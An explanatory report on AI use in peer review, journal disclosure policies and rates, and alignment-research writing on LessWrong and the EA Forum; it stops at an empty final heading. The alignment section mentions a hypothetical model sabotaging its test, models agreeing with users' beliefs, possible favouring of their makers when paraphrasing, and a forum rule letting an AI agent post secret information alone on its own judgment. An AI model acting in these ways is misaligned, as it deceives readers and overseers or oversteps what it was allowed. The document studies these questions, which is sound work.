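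AI review scores seem to predict acceptance less well than human scores. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human review and one AI review. An accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82% of the time with human scores and 71% with AI scores, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favours humans, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average over more reviews is steadier. The committee members who made the decisions had also read the reviews and may have discounted those that looked generated.

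In 2026, AAAI, another large AI conference, officially added an AI review to each paper's human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Baumann and colleagues note that the same respondents found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues.

The gap at ICLR doesn't prove that using a model makes a reviewer more generous, because reviewers chose whether to use one, and those who hand over a whole review might have written a quick, kind one anyway. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment at ICML, a conference of similar standing that received 24,661 papers in 2026. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed them for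 understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging papers. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, and the acceptance rates 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5–7% longer.

This is much better evidence than the ICLR comparison, but it answers a narrower question. It shows that letting reviewers use a model for reading and polishing barely changes scores. It provides little evidence about reviews written entirely by a model, which neither rule allowed. Some reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. Still, 91.5% of the second group used a model in some way, so the groups differed widely in use, and a large effect of ordinary assistance should have shown up.

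Conferences have had little success policing any of this. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose LLM use, and it uses detectors only to pick out cases for a person to check, because they can raise false alarms. ICML marked its PDFs so that it could tell when a reviewer had given one to a model. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML caught about 1% of all reviews this way and rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had agreed to the ban. The 1% is far below the 22.5% who admitted breaking the ban when nobody could identify them.

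## Disclosure statements: what authors say and what they do

Authors who disclose AI use must do so under their own names, to the editor who will decide on their paper, whereas the ICML reviewers who admitted breaking the LLM ban were anonymous. In most of the journal collections that researchers have checked, fewer than 3% of papers contain a disclosure, far below most estimates of the share of authors who use a model. Some authors who use a model without disclosing it are breaking a journal's rule. Others submitted to a journal without such a rule, or only used the model to fix their grammar, which several publishers don't require authors to disclose.

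### Policies and AI use in 5,114 journals

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the largest study of whether AI policies work. He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy for the other 1,529, so about 70% of the journals had one. By October 2025, almost 800 more journals required disclosure, which raised the share with a policy to about 85%.

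He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text the journals published by applying Liang and colleagues' mixture method to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. The estimated share rose from 2023 onwards, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. The excess-word method and two other checks gave similar trends.

The study's title calls this a failure to curb AI use, but only the 27 journals with a ban were trying to curb it. Almost all the policies (96.8%) allow AI help with writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect slower growth. The comparison is also imprecise because He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having a policy for the whole period. Many authors also write a paper before they choose a journal, and send it to another when the first one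 rejects it.

Disclosure rates are a better test of a disclosure rule. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They suggest that policies may be leading some researchers to declare their use. But two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, and such journals make up 70% of their list of journals. Unless journals with a policy publish far fewer papers each than the others, we would expect roughly the same share if the policies had no effect on disclosure.

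### How the 40-to-1 ratio works

He and Bu conclude that in early 2025 one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical evidence of it. They calculated this ratio by dividing their estimate of AI content by the disclosure rate of 0.43%, which implies that the estimate was about 17%.

The disclosure rate is a share of papers, but the mixture method estimates a share of text. It estimates the blend of human and model writing that would produce the adjectives in a whole group of abstracts, not how the model-written text is spread among them. Among 10,000 papers, 43 would have a disclosure. If a model wrote every word of the affected abstracts, 17% of the text would correspond to about 1,700 papers, or 40 for each paper with a disclosure. If a model rewrote only a third of each affected abstract, it would correspond to about 5,200 papers, or 120 for each paper with a disclosure.

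The two numbers also cover different kinds of use. Liang and colleagues' method barely detects light editing, while the disclosures He and Bu found are mostly about editing and readability. An author who used ChatGPT to fix the grammar and said so would add to the disclosures but hardly at all to the estimated AI content. The ratio still shows that disclosure is rare compared with any plausible amount of use, but because of this mismatch it doesn't measure how many authors hide their AI use for each one who admits it.

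Saad and Ting found that 0.81% of the astronomy papers they studied from 2025 disclosed using a model, while an estimated 54% showed signs of one, or about one disclosure for every 66 such papers. The ratio would be very different with their other estimates for 2025. It would be about 107 to 1 with 87%, one of the figures they got by using marker words drawn from astronomy papers, and 44 to 1 with 36%, the lowest in any of their tests.

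To check whether their search had missed disclosures, Saad and Ting drew 150 papers from 2024 to 2026 in which they had found none. They had a model look for any AI-related term near the end of each paper and read the three candidates themselves. None was a disclosure. They conclude that they missed disclosures in fewer than 2% of papers, but 2% is more than twice the 0.81% they found. If the true disclosure rate were 2.8%, the ratio would fall from 66 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The ratio is therefore much less certain than it looks, although nearly all papers with signs of LLM use would still lack a disclosure.

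### Asking authors on the submission form

An author who doesn't mention AI may have hidden its use, forgotten to disclose it or never thought of disclosing it. Some journals reduce this ambiguity by requiring every author to answer a question about AI use before submitting. The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and other American medical journals, has done this since 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers for 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 of its journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use for 2,257 manuscripts (2.7%), and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period.

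The later published version of the study reports an overall rate of 3.3%, according to a news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). In a reply to a reader's letter, *Author AI Disclosure*, the researchers mention rates of up to 6%.

BMJ Group has required authors to disclose AI use since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%), and 87% of those disclosures said it was to improve the writing. Only 7.5% of the disclosures mentioned translation, although more than half of all submissions came from Asia.

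AlFayyad and colleagues say that the share of submissions disclosing AI use was highest in Europe, at 31.0%, and lowest in Oceania, at 1.0%. The European figure can't be right, since 31% of European submissions would be about 2,000 manuscripts, more than the total number of disclosures. The percentages are presumably each region's share of the disclosures, which would mean that about 6.8% of European submissions and 2.0% of those from Oceania disclosed AI use. These rates fit the reported odds ratio of 3.61. Most submissions from Oceania probably come from Australia and New Zealand, where fewer authors need help with English.

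*JAMA Network Open* provides the best evidence on how asking authors directly affects disclosure, because figures exist for both its submission form and its published acknowledgments. In the submissions that Perlis and colleagues studied, 4.1% of authors submitting to this journal declared AI use. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025 and found that 15 (0.2%) disclosed an LLM's help with the writing.

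The gap is somewhat narrower than that, because the articles go back to before ChatGPT and the form also covers other uses, such as data analysis. If all 15 notes date from the second half of the period, and only the 58% of declarations that concerned editing or drafting count, the comparison is roughly 0.4% with 2.4%, still a factor of six. Some of the remaining gap could come from editors rejecting more of the manuscripts that declared AI use, or from authors putting the note in the Methods section, where Wolfrath and colleagues didn't look. But many authors who tick "yes" on a form probably never write a note that readers can see.

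| Collection | Period | Where authors disclose | Papers | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, He and Bu | 2023 to early 2025 | note in the published paper | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open* articles, Wolfrath and colleagues | January 2022 – March 2025 | acknowledgments | 7,251 | 0.2% |
| Astronomy preprints, Saad and Ting | 2025 | note in the paper | not given for 2025 alone | 0.81% |
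| JAMA Network submissions, Perlis and colleagues | September 2023 – May 2025 | question at submission | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| BMJ Group submissions, AlFayyad and colleagues | April – November 2024 | required at submission | 25,114 | 5.7% |

Asking directly raises disclosure, but only to a few percent. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 52% of biomedical papers from 2024 showed signs of LLM use. The published version of the BMJ study, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), compares its 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the surveys cover a researcher's work in general and the form covers one manuscript. A researcher who used ChatGPT on one paper in five would say "yes" to the survey and could truthfully say "no" on four of the five forms. The manuscripts also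 had between eight and nine authors on average, and whoever fills in the form may not know whether the others used AI.

Even so, the gap between 52% and 5.7% is hard to explain unless a good number of authors either answered falsely or believed that their use didn't count. The answers from JAMA Network's reviewers suggest caution about admitting AI use. The publisher advises reviewers not to enter confidential manuscripts into AI models, and no more than 0.9% of reviewers at any journal declared using AI.

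### What the rules let authors leave out

Whether authors break a rule by not disclosing AI use depends on the journal, and the rules sometimes differ between web pages of the same publisher. Medical journals follow the guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. It asks authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and to describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that editors may treat nondisclosure as misconduct "in some circumstances".

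ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* calls AI spelling and grammar correction "generally viewed as acceptable". The same passage tells authors to disclose if and how they used an LLM, but an author could easily take "acceptable" as permission to leave grammar correction out of the disclosure. Editors should also expect that some authors will not admit to using an LLM when asked.

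The publishers differ on the same point:

| Publisher | Spelling and grammar checks | Heavier editing of the language |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | no declaration needed | declare substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation |
| JAMA Network, November 2024 | no disclosure needed | disclose, naming the tool, version and date |
| BMJ | no exemption | describe what tool, why and how |
| Springer Nature, older page | "AI assisted copy editing" needs no declaration | not covered by the exemption if it goes beyond copy editing |
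| Springer Nature, newer guidance | "AI assisted copy editing" should be declared | declare; extensive copy editing also calls for caution |

Elsevier's rule is in its *Generative AI policies for journals*, and the JAMA Network row comes from Sakhnovsky's *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?*. The JAMA Network has since revised its guidance, which now includes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

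Springer Nature appears to have reversed its position on disclosing AI-assisted copy editing. One page on its site, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempts such editing, while its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks authors to declare it. The *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026), dated August, list extensive copy editing among the uses that require caution, along with suggesting analyses and comparing results with the literature.

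At Elsevier, an author who uses a chatbot to correct verb endings in a manuscript need not disclose it, but one who uses it to break up overlong sentences probably must. BMJ journals require disclosure of both. BMJ's *AI use* defines AI to include any technology that uses machine learning or natural-language processing, which arguably covers the grammar checker in a word processor. It also asks authors to disclose any AI use they know of in the key sources they cite.

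The exemptions matter a great deal for the counts, because most authors who disclose using AI say they used it for editing. Editing accounted for 87% of the BMJ disclosures and almost all of the astronomy ones. If most authors who disclosed nothing had also used a model only for grammar, many of them would have complied with Elsevier's rule. But authors can't always tell when a model has done more than check grammar. If a model asked to fix the language also changes "may be" to "is", an author who misses the change has no reason to think a declaration is due.

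Many computer-science conferences have no policy on AI disclosure. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found one at 35 of 65 leading conferences. Of those 35, 29 borrow closely from the policies of the field's four big societies, and 21 link to or quote the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Each society has made only one to four changes to its policy since early 2023, all minor. None of the four policies specifies which details authors should include in a disclosure, but ACM and the Association for Computational Linguistics give conditions for when disclosure is necessary, and ACM tells authors who are unsure to disclose.

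### What computer scientists disclose

Disclosure is far more common at two conferences that ask for it. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a model to extract statements about AI use from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025. They found statements in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section about AI use, and EMNLP let them disclose it either in the text or on a submission checklist.

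ICLR has the highest disclosure rate of all these collections, even though its statements appear in the paper itself rather than on a form, like the notes that astronomers hardly ever write. A form is therefore not the only way to get authors to disclose. ICLR authors study language models, so they may find using one less embarrassing than cardiologists would. The conference also told them where to put the statement, which makes leaving it out a more deliberate choice.

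Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. A detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement says that the model only refined the language and had no part in the ideas or the experiments. That may be true of some of the 95 papers, but the statement was not written to describe any particular one.

Authors also most often disclose the uses of AI that their colleagues think least need disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). The table compares some of these ratings with the share of disclosure statements that mention each task.

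| Task | How necessary to disclose | ICLR 2026 statements | EMNLP 2025 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

The mismatch doesn't prove that authors are concealing the serious uses. Far more authors edit papers with a model than generate data with one, so editing should appear in more disclosures. Showing concealment would require knowing how many of these papers contain model-generated data.

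The ratings also depended on the amount of human control. They rose by about half a point when the survey described the AI as doing most of the work with loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when the author did most of it. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' networks, and they disagreed widely. Still, 71% expected a statement in which the authors take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements contained one.

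### Why authors stay silent

Unclear rules are the most common explanation. He and Bu think that many authors don't know the policies or can't tell how much AI use requires a declaration. The JAMA Network researchers suspect that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose. In the opinion paper *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, the obstetrician Matsubara (2026) complains that many journals require disclosure for editing but not for checking grammar, and that the boundary between them is unclear.

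Vague rules can't fully explain why authors don't disclose AI use, since they could disclose whenever in doubt, as ACM advises. Authors may instead have stopped thinking of a chatbot as worth mentioning, just as few papers mention a spell checker. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a 2025 survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, in which the potential reasons for not disclosing included authors' judgment that their use was appropriate and the feeling that everyone does it. That feeling will presumably become more common as more people use the models, so voluntary disclosures could become less informative over time.

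Memory is a less obvious obstacle to accurate disclosure. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, describe an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and came up with ideas alone, with AI help or with a mixture of the two. A week later, many misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, and they made the most mistakes on the mixed tasks. An author filling in a submission form may have to remember how a year's worth of drafts were written.

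Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed DAISY, a form that takes authors through their use of AI step by step and then generates a disclosure statement. They had 31 academics each write one statement without the form and one with it. The statements made with the form were 127 characters longer on average and described more clearly which parts of the research and writing had involved AI. Participants felt no less comfortable with them. The study measured how complete the statements were but not whether they were true, which would require a record of what each participant had done.

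Fear is another reason authors may not disclose AI use. Matsubara describes authors who worry that reviewers will mark down a well-written manuscript if a note credits an AI with the polish. He adds that they may also worry that an editor who sees important data in awkward English could ask why they didn't use AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing help with translation can also reveal to reviewers that an author isn't a native speaker, and they suggest that conferences hide such disclosures during review. The 2020 experiment on non-native English in abstracts suggests that second-language authors have reason to worry about this.

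### Does disclosure cost the author trust?

The experiments on this question disagree, probably because they compare different things. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Reif and colleagues, in which people rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less motivated and less worth hiring than those who got help from another person. He and Bu cite Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025). According to its subtitle, disclosing AI use "erodes trust".

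According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed people research abstracts with and without notes on how much a person and an LLM had each contributed. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and those written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. Without a note, readers speculated about where the text came from instead of judging its quality. Including a note increased their trust.

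The study of employees compared AI help with human help, which people generally don't hold against anyone. In the study of abstracts, the comparison was with readers who weren't told whether AI was used, and such readers may now assume the worst. Authors today are closer to the second situation. If readers already suspect that most papers involve a model, disclosing its use for language editing could improve their opinion.

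The same result gives authors a reason to describe every use of AI as editing, since drafting is what lowers trust. That would help explain why disclosures mention proofreading so much more often than drafting, and why 95 ICLR papers share a paragraph that discloses only polishing. But the experiment tested readers of abstracts, and reviewers deciding whether to accept a paper may react differently. A conference could test this by showing the disclosure statement to a random half of each paper's reviewers and comparing the scores.

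Disclosure may also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that if a detector flags a paper, an earlier disclosure is evidence of what the author did. This could matter especially to authors writing in a second language.

### Checks that don't rely on the author's word

Editors who can't rely on disclosure could run a detector, and BMJ reserves the right to use screening tools before and after publication. But the results could often conflict with what authors disclose. Wolfrath and colleagues ran Originality.AI, a commercial detector, on the 7,251 *JAMA Network Open* articles, and it flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI-generated text. The flagged share rose from none in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Only 6 of the 195 (3.1%) had disclosed LLM help with the writing.

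The detector also flagged up to 2.2% of the articles in some months before generative AI became popular, and most of those were probably false alarms. It missed 9 of the 15 articles whose authors had said they used an LLM. Those authors may have used it too lightly to reach the 10% threshold.

Looking up a paper's references gives firmer evidence. Models sometimes invent references, which Saad and Ting name as the main documented failure of unsupervised model use. An editor can check in a minute whether a cited article exists, without guessing who wrote the prose. If it doesn't exist, the authors can't have read it, and that is a problem whatever tool they used. A wrong year or a misspelled name is weaker evidence, since people have always made those mistakes.

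The check would catch an author who pasted in a literature review without reading it, but not one who had a model write the whole Discussion around references from their own files. It would also miss a real reference that doesn't support the sentence it follows, which is harder to spot and could mislead more readers. ICMJE makes authors responsible for attribution and full citations, so a fabricated reference breaks its rules even if the authors disclosed every use of AI.

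The program committee of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, explains its experiment for 2027 in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The committee thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and show the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

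The video tests whether a person understands the paper, which a disclosure statement can't show. A mathematician who had a model tidy the English would pass, as they should, and so would one who let a model find the proof and then worked through it carefully. An author could still read out a model-written script, and a committee with well over a thousand submissions can't question everyone. The public list may do more to discourage such scripts, because colleagues can ask about any paper on it. The approach also suits a field where a proof is either right or wrong. But in a medical paper, an author could explain the trial well on video and still not have noticed that the abstract now has "reduces" where the draft had "was associated with".

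## Alignment research: a field that writes with the systems it studies

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of it is experimental, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users. Some of it is argument about systems that nobody has built yet, which readers can judge only from the text. When a model edits an alignment paper and wrongly changes "may" to "is", the mistake could be about the model itself, the company that made it or the version that will replace it, unlike a mistake in a paper about wetlands.

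Some alignment research appears on arXiv and at machine-learning conferences such as ICLR. Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong, a public forum, and on the Alignment Forum, which the same team runs. The Alignment Forum restricts who can post, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. AI companies publish safety findings in system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in tests, and in risk reports, which assess the danger from their models. Journal editors don't handle these posts and company documents, so the disclosure rules of medical journals and publishers don't apply to them, and the forums' moderators have had to write their own.

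### LessWrong's rules

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern proposed that people should have to improve AI text before posting it, unless they openly present it as a sample of model output. LessWrong adopted a similar policy in March 2025. Established users could write with a model's help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and spent at least one minute per 50 words. New users could not submit any AI text.

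The 2025 policy also has a section for AI agents, which is still in force. An agent normally needs a human co-author who vouches for the work. But an agent may post alone if it has information few people know and believes, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if someone would rather keep the information secret.

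The same policy told authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. According to LessWrong, this was a de facto ban on LLM writing, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. In March 2026, the team replaced it with a rule based on who wrote the text. Text that counts as LLM output must now go into a block labelled with the model's name or into a collapsed section.

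| How the author produced the text | Counts as LLM output |
|---|---|
| A model wrote all of it | yes |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it substantially | yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | yes |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it lightly | no |
| A person wrote it using facts or arguments found with a model's help | no |
| Code | no |

When asked what counts as "substantially", the team said they would know it when they saw it. In replies to users, they put the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. A dictated post counts as the author's own if the model only tidies the transcript. The site also began automatically rejecting posts that score too high on an AI detector, regardless of who wrote them, and lowered the threshold.

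LessWrong has this rule because it sees a post as a kind of testimony, from which readers expect to learn what the author believes. If someone asks why the author is so sure of a claim, it is a bad sign if the honest answer is "re-reading it, it turns out I'm not actually that confident". The team also warn that a model's edits often add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and that authors miss these changes because they struggle to keep their attention on typical LLM prose. The rewriting experiments support the warning about edits, as does the finding that recent GPT models add caveats when asked to prepare a text for review.

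### How much of the writing comes from a model

The best measurement of AI writing on LessWrong comes from Ruby (2026), a moderator of the site. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* reports the results of running Pangram, the AI detector the site uses, on samples of 160 posts a year, half by new users and half by established ones. Pangram flagged 16% of new users' posts in 2024 and 74% in 2026. Among established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%. With 80 posts in each group, the rise among established users is only from about two posts to five, which could be chance. The rise among new users, from about 13 posts to 59, is too large to be chance.

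Ruby looked for false alarms by running the detector on 1,226 passages from before 2020 that seemed likely to fool it, and it flagged none. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.24% per passage. The company claims a rate of 0.0041%, according to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), but 1,226 passages are too few to test that. Even at 0.24%, false alarms would be too rare to cast doubt on the finding that models wrote most of what new users now submit. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, one person who screened submissions thought that people would be unable to recognize AI writing within months. With the help of software, moderators evidently still can in many cases.

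The 6% figure for established users is harder to trust, because the detector misses some kinds of help. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told LessWrong that he had written several widely read posts with substantial LLM assistance, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. All four posts he listed scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Ronacher, a programmer, describes the opposite experience among people who use a model as an assistant. Pangram labels their posts 100% AI, though they don't see them that way. TheScores seem to depend on whose phrasing survives. So 6% is probably a fair estimate of how many established users post text in a model's own words, but too low for how many use a model to write.

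The samples also cover all of LessWrong, including posts on diet and baldness, so they don't give a rate for alignment research. The closest figure for papers is that 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions included a statement about AI use, but ICLR covers all of machine learning.

The studies of scientific papers counted words in journals, preprints and conference papers, so they don't cover system cards or risk reports. The excess-word method would also be hard to apply to company documents, because it needs several years of texts from before ChatGPT, and companies had published hardly any system cards by then.

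In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The figure measures research work rather than writing, and it covers much more than alignment, but a model that led a project probably also helped write it up. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Lenient ratings could have raised the 26% somewhat, but leniency alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), an earlier survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, described radical changes in the work of software developers, but it also provides little evidence about who writes the company's safety documents.

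### One word in a warning

A small change in how certain a claim sounds can do more damage in a safety report than in most papers, because people outside the field read safety reports to decide how worried to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covers a report in which Anthropic describes a future where models build their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. In that scenario, occasional alignment failures could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

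If a model polishes that sentence and drops "could", Anthropic's warning becomes a prediction that the company will lose control of its own products. If the model writes "might in principle" instead, a policymaker may treat the problem as too remote to plan for. If it summarises the passage in one sentence and leaves out the scenario, the warning seems to be about the models people use today. All three versions read well, and the first involves the same kind of edit as Gemini's change from "may be" to "is" in the finding about happiness after a birth. The word "could" is The Decoder's own, outside the quotation marks, so The Decoder had already rewritten Anthropic's sentence before these readers saw it.

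Firmer wording can make a safety claim more reassuring as well as more alarming. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI made its internal research significantly faster but did "not yet believe" that the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A rewrite saying that research "is not moving twice as fast" would be more reassuring, because it would present a judgment as a measurement and, without "yet", lose the hint that the answer may soon change. A model that tends to make claims firmer would therefore make both warnings and reassurances sound more settled than their authors meant, and readers could not correct for this by becoming generally more or less worried.

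Added caveats can also help or mislead readers, depending on the result they qualify. If a model sabotaged its test in 3 of 100 runs in a hypothetical study, a rewrite might add that "these runs do not establish a general tendency", which is true but makes the warning easier to ignore. The same caveat would be useful after a report of no sabotage in 100 runs, since a test that small could easily miss a rare behaviour.

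These shifts matter more if readers respond to tone. Belem and colleagues cite two studies in which people's beliefs changed more when a model's wording was more confident.

### Models editing claims about models

The particular worry in this field is that a model might describe itself, its maker or its successors too favorably. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, a commenter praised two posts in which the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit had credited Claude with the writing. In one of them, *AI Assistants Should Have a Direct Line to Their Developers*, Claude wrote up the case for giving AI assistants like itself a new channel to the companies that make them. The idea may well be a good one, and the commenter suspected that Kulveit's side of the conversation with Claude had supplied most of the content. The credit lets readers know that Claude may have shaped the emphasis, but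 they can't tell whether the emphasis in any given sentence is his or Claude's.

The rewriting experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether models favour their makers when they revise text. Belem and colleagues found that a model's agreement with a claim did not predict whether it made the claim firmer. This is mildly reassuring, because favouring a maker would presumably work through that kind of preference. However, student essays on self-driving cars became more favourable to the technology after models revised them, though that is only one topic.

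Neither Belem and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues could have detected a model favouring its own maker. The texts they used predated ChatGPT, so the claims were about antibiotics or text classifiers, not Claude or GPT-6.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether AI models favour their own company's models when paraphrasing. They could collect a few hundred sentences reporting that a model had misbehaved, make copies that name Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in turn, and have each company's model paraphrase all of them. If Claude softened "Claude misled the user" more often than "Gemini misled the user", and Gemini did the reverse, that would be good evidence of favouritism. Comparing each model's paraphrases only with its own would cancel out any general habit of strengthening or softening claims. A person or several companies' models would have to judge the paraphrases, because a GPT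 judge, for example, could share the bias being tested.

A null result would not rule out that models reinforce their users' views. Belem and colleagues point to research showing that models tend to go along with what their users believe. An author who tells the model that deception is everywhere may get a paper with firmer claims about it, and an author at an AI company who wants a calm tone may get a calmer paper. This would be very hard to spot in a company's own risk report, since the company already has reasons to describe its models favorably and human editors can also soften the wording. The extra bias from the model may therefore be small there. It would matter more in papers by outside researchers, whom readers trust because they don't work for the company.

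### Faster writing and more writers

The benefits are easiest to see in individual cases. Nanda's posts show an expert publishing ideas faster with no loss of quality that readers noticed. Another LessWrong user, two thirds of the way through a long series similarly written from dictation that Claude tidied up, did not think the result was worse than usual. A third user reported that a comment written with Claude got 13 upvotes while one written alone in the same thread got 1. Two comments are too few to show that Claude helped, but the user's complaint that their own phrasing doesn't come across to other people must be common.

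Second-language authors benefit from AI writing assistance in alignment research, as they do in journals. The effective altruism movement's EA Forum (2026) recommends in its rules on AI text that non-native speakers have a model correct their grammar, and it also allows them to have the model redraft the full text.

AI writing assistance makes more work for readers. The EA Forum's moderators describe many posts that look worth reading but turn out to contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. In their standard rejection notice, LessWrong's moderators write that they receive many AI essays and papers every day, that most don't argue clearly, and that they lack the time to review them all thoroughly. A model can cut the time it takes to write a weak post from a day to ten minutes, but a moderator still needs as long as before to recognize it as weak.

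Labels are supposed to let readers choose what to read, but they may also lead them to skip good work. Nanda expected to take an LLM block as a sign of a "high probability of slop" and said that, if he had to label his posts, he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The team answered that his posts were fine as they were. That was sensible in his case, but new users have no way of knowing that the moderators apply a looser rule than the written one, which seemed to Nanda to require a label on his posts.

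The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their AI use. Some disclosed uses that nobody needed to know about, and others prefaced low-effort generated posts with a claim to have edited them substantially. Since July 2026, the forum has instead labelled posts automatically by their Pangram score, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". Authors can see the label before they publish and dispute it. Automatic labelling removes the temptation to lie, but a post like Nanda's would get no label.

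An author can avoid most of these problems by asking a model for criticism and then making every change by hand, which the LessWrong team recommend for serious writing. A commenter on the 2025 policy had a model respond to a draft as a particular kind of alignment researcher would. The draft became much better, but the commenter never published it.

### Arguments nobody has thought through

Writers often discover that a step is missing when they write an argument out in full. If a model fills the gap with a fluent sentence, the author may never notice the gap. Authors can still read the text and decide whether they agree. Nanda proposed this as the standard, with authors confirming that they stand by a post as much as if they had written every word.

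A member of the LessWrong team agreed that this was roughly the right standard but had been surprised by how badly people, including respected users, judge whether they meet it. Agreeing with a sentence takes less effort than writing it, so agreement is a weaker test of belief. Another commenter objected that purely human writing doesn't meet the standard either, since people constantly publish claims they can't defend. The reply was that LLM writing is much worse in this respect, which is plausible. Both the team member's observation and this reply are impressions, and no one in the discussion offered data.

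The rule on wording does not address careless use of a model for research. LessWrong had promoted a post on solar storms whose author had used an LLM in the research. A user later showed it to an expert, who found its plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought its main point held and the complaints about the LLM were misdirected. The 2026 rule lets an author use facts that a model found without labeling them, as long as a person writes the sentences. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that this has the priorities backwards, because someone who puts a model's bad reasoning into their own words does more harm than someone who checks the reasoning and lets the model write.

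The commenter is right as far as readers want to know whether a claim is true, but the wording also matters to readers who want to know what a particular researcher thinks. Much of the disagreement in alignment is about how likely various disasters are, and nobody can look up the answer, so researchers often rely on one another's judgment. This is a fair argument for LessWrong's concern with testimony.

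### The same few editors

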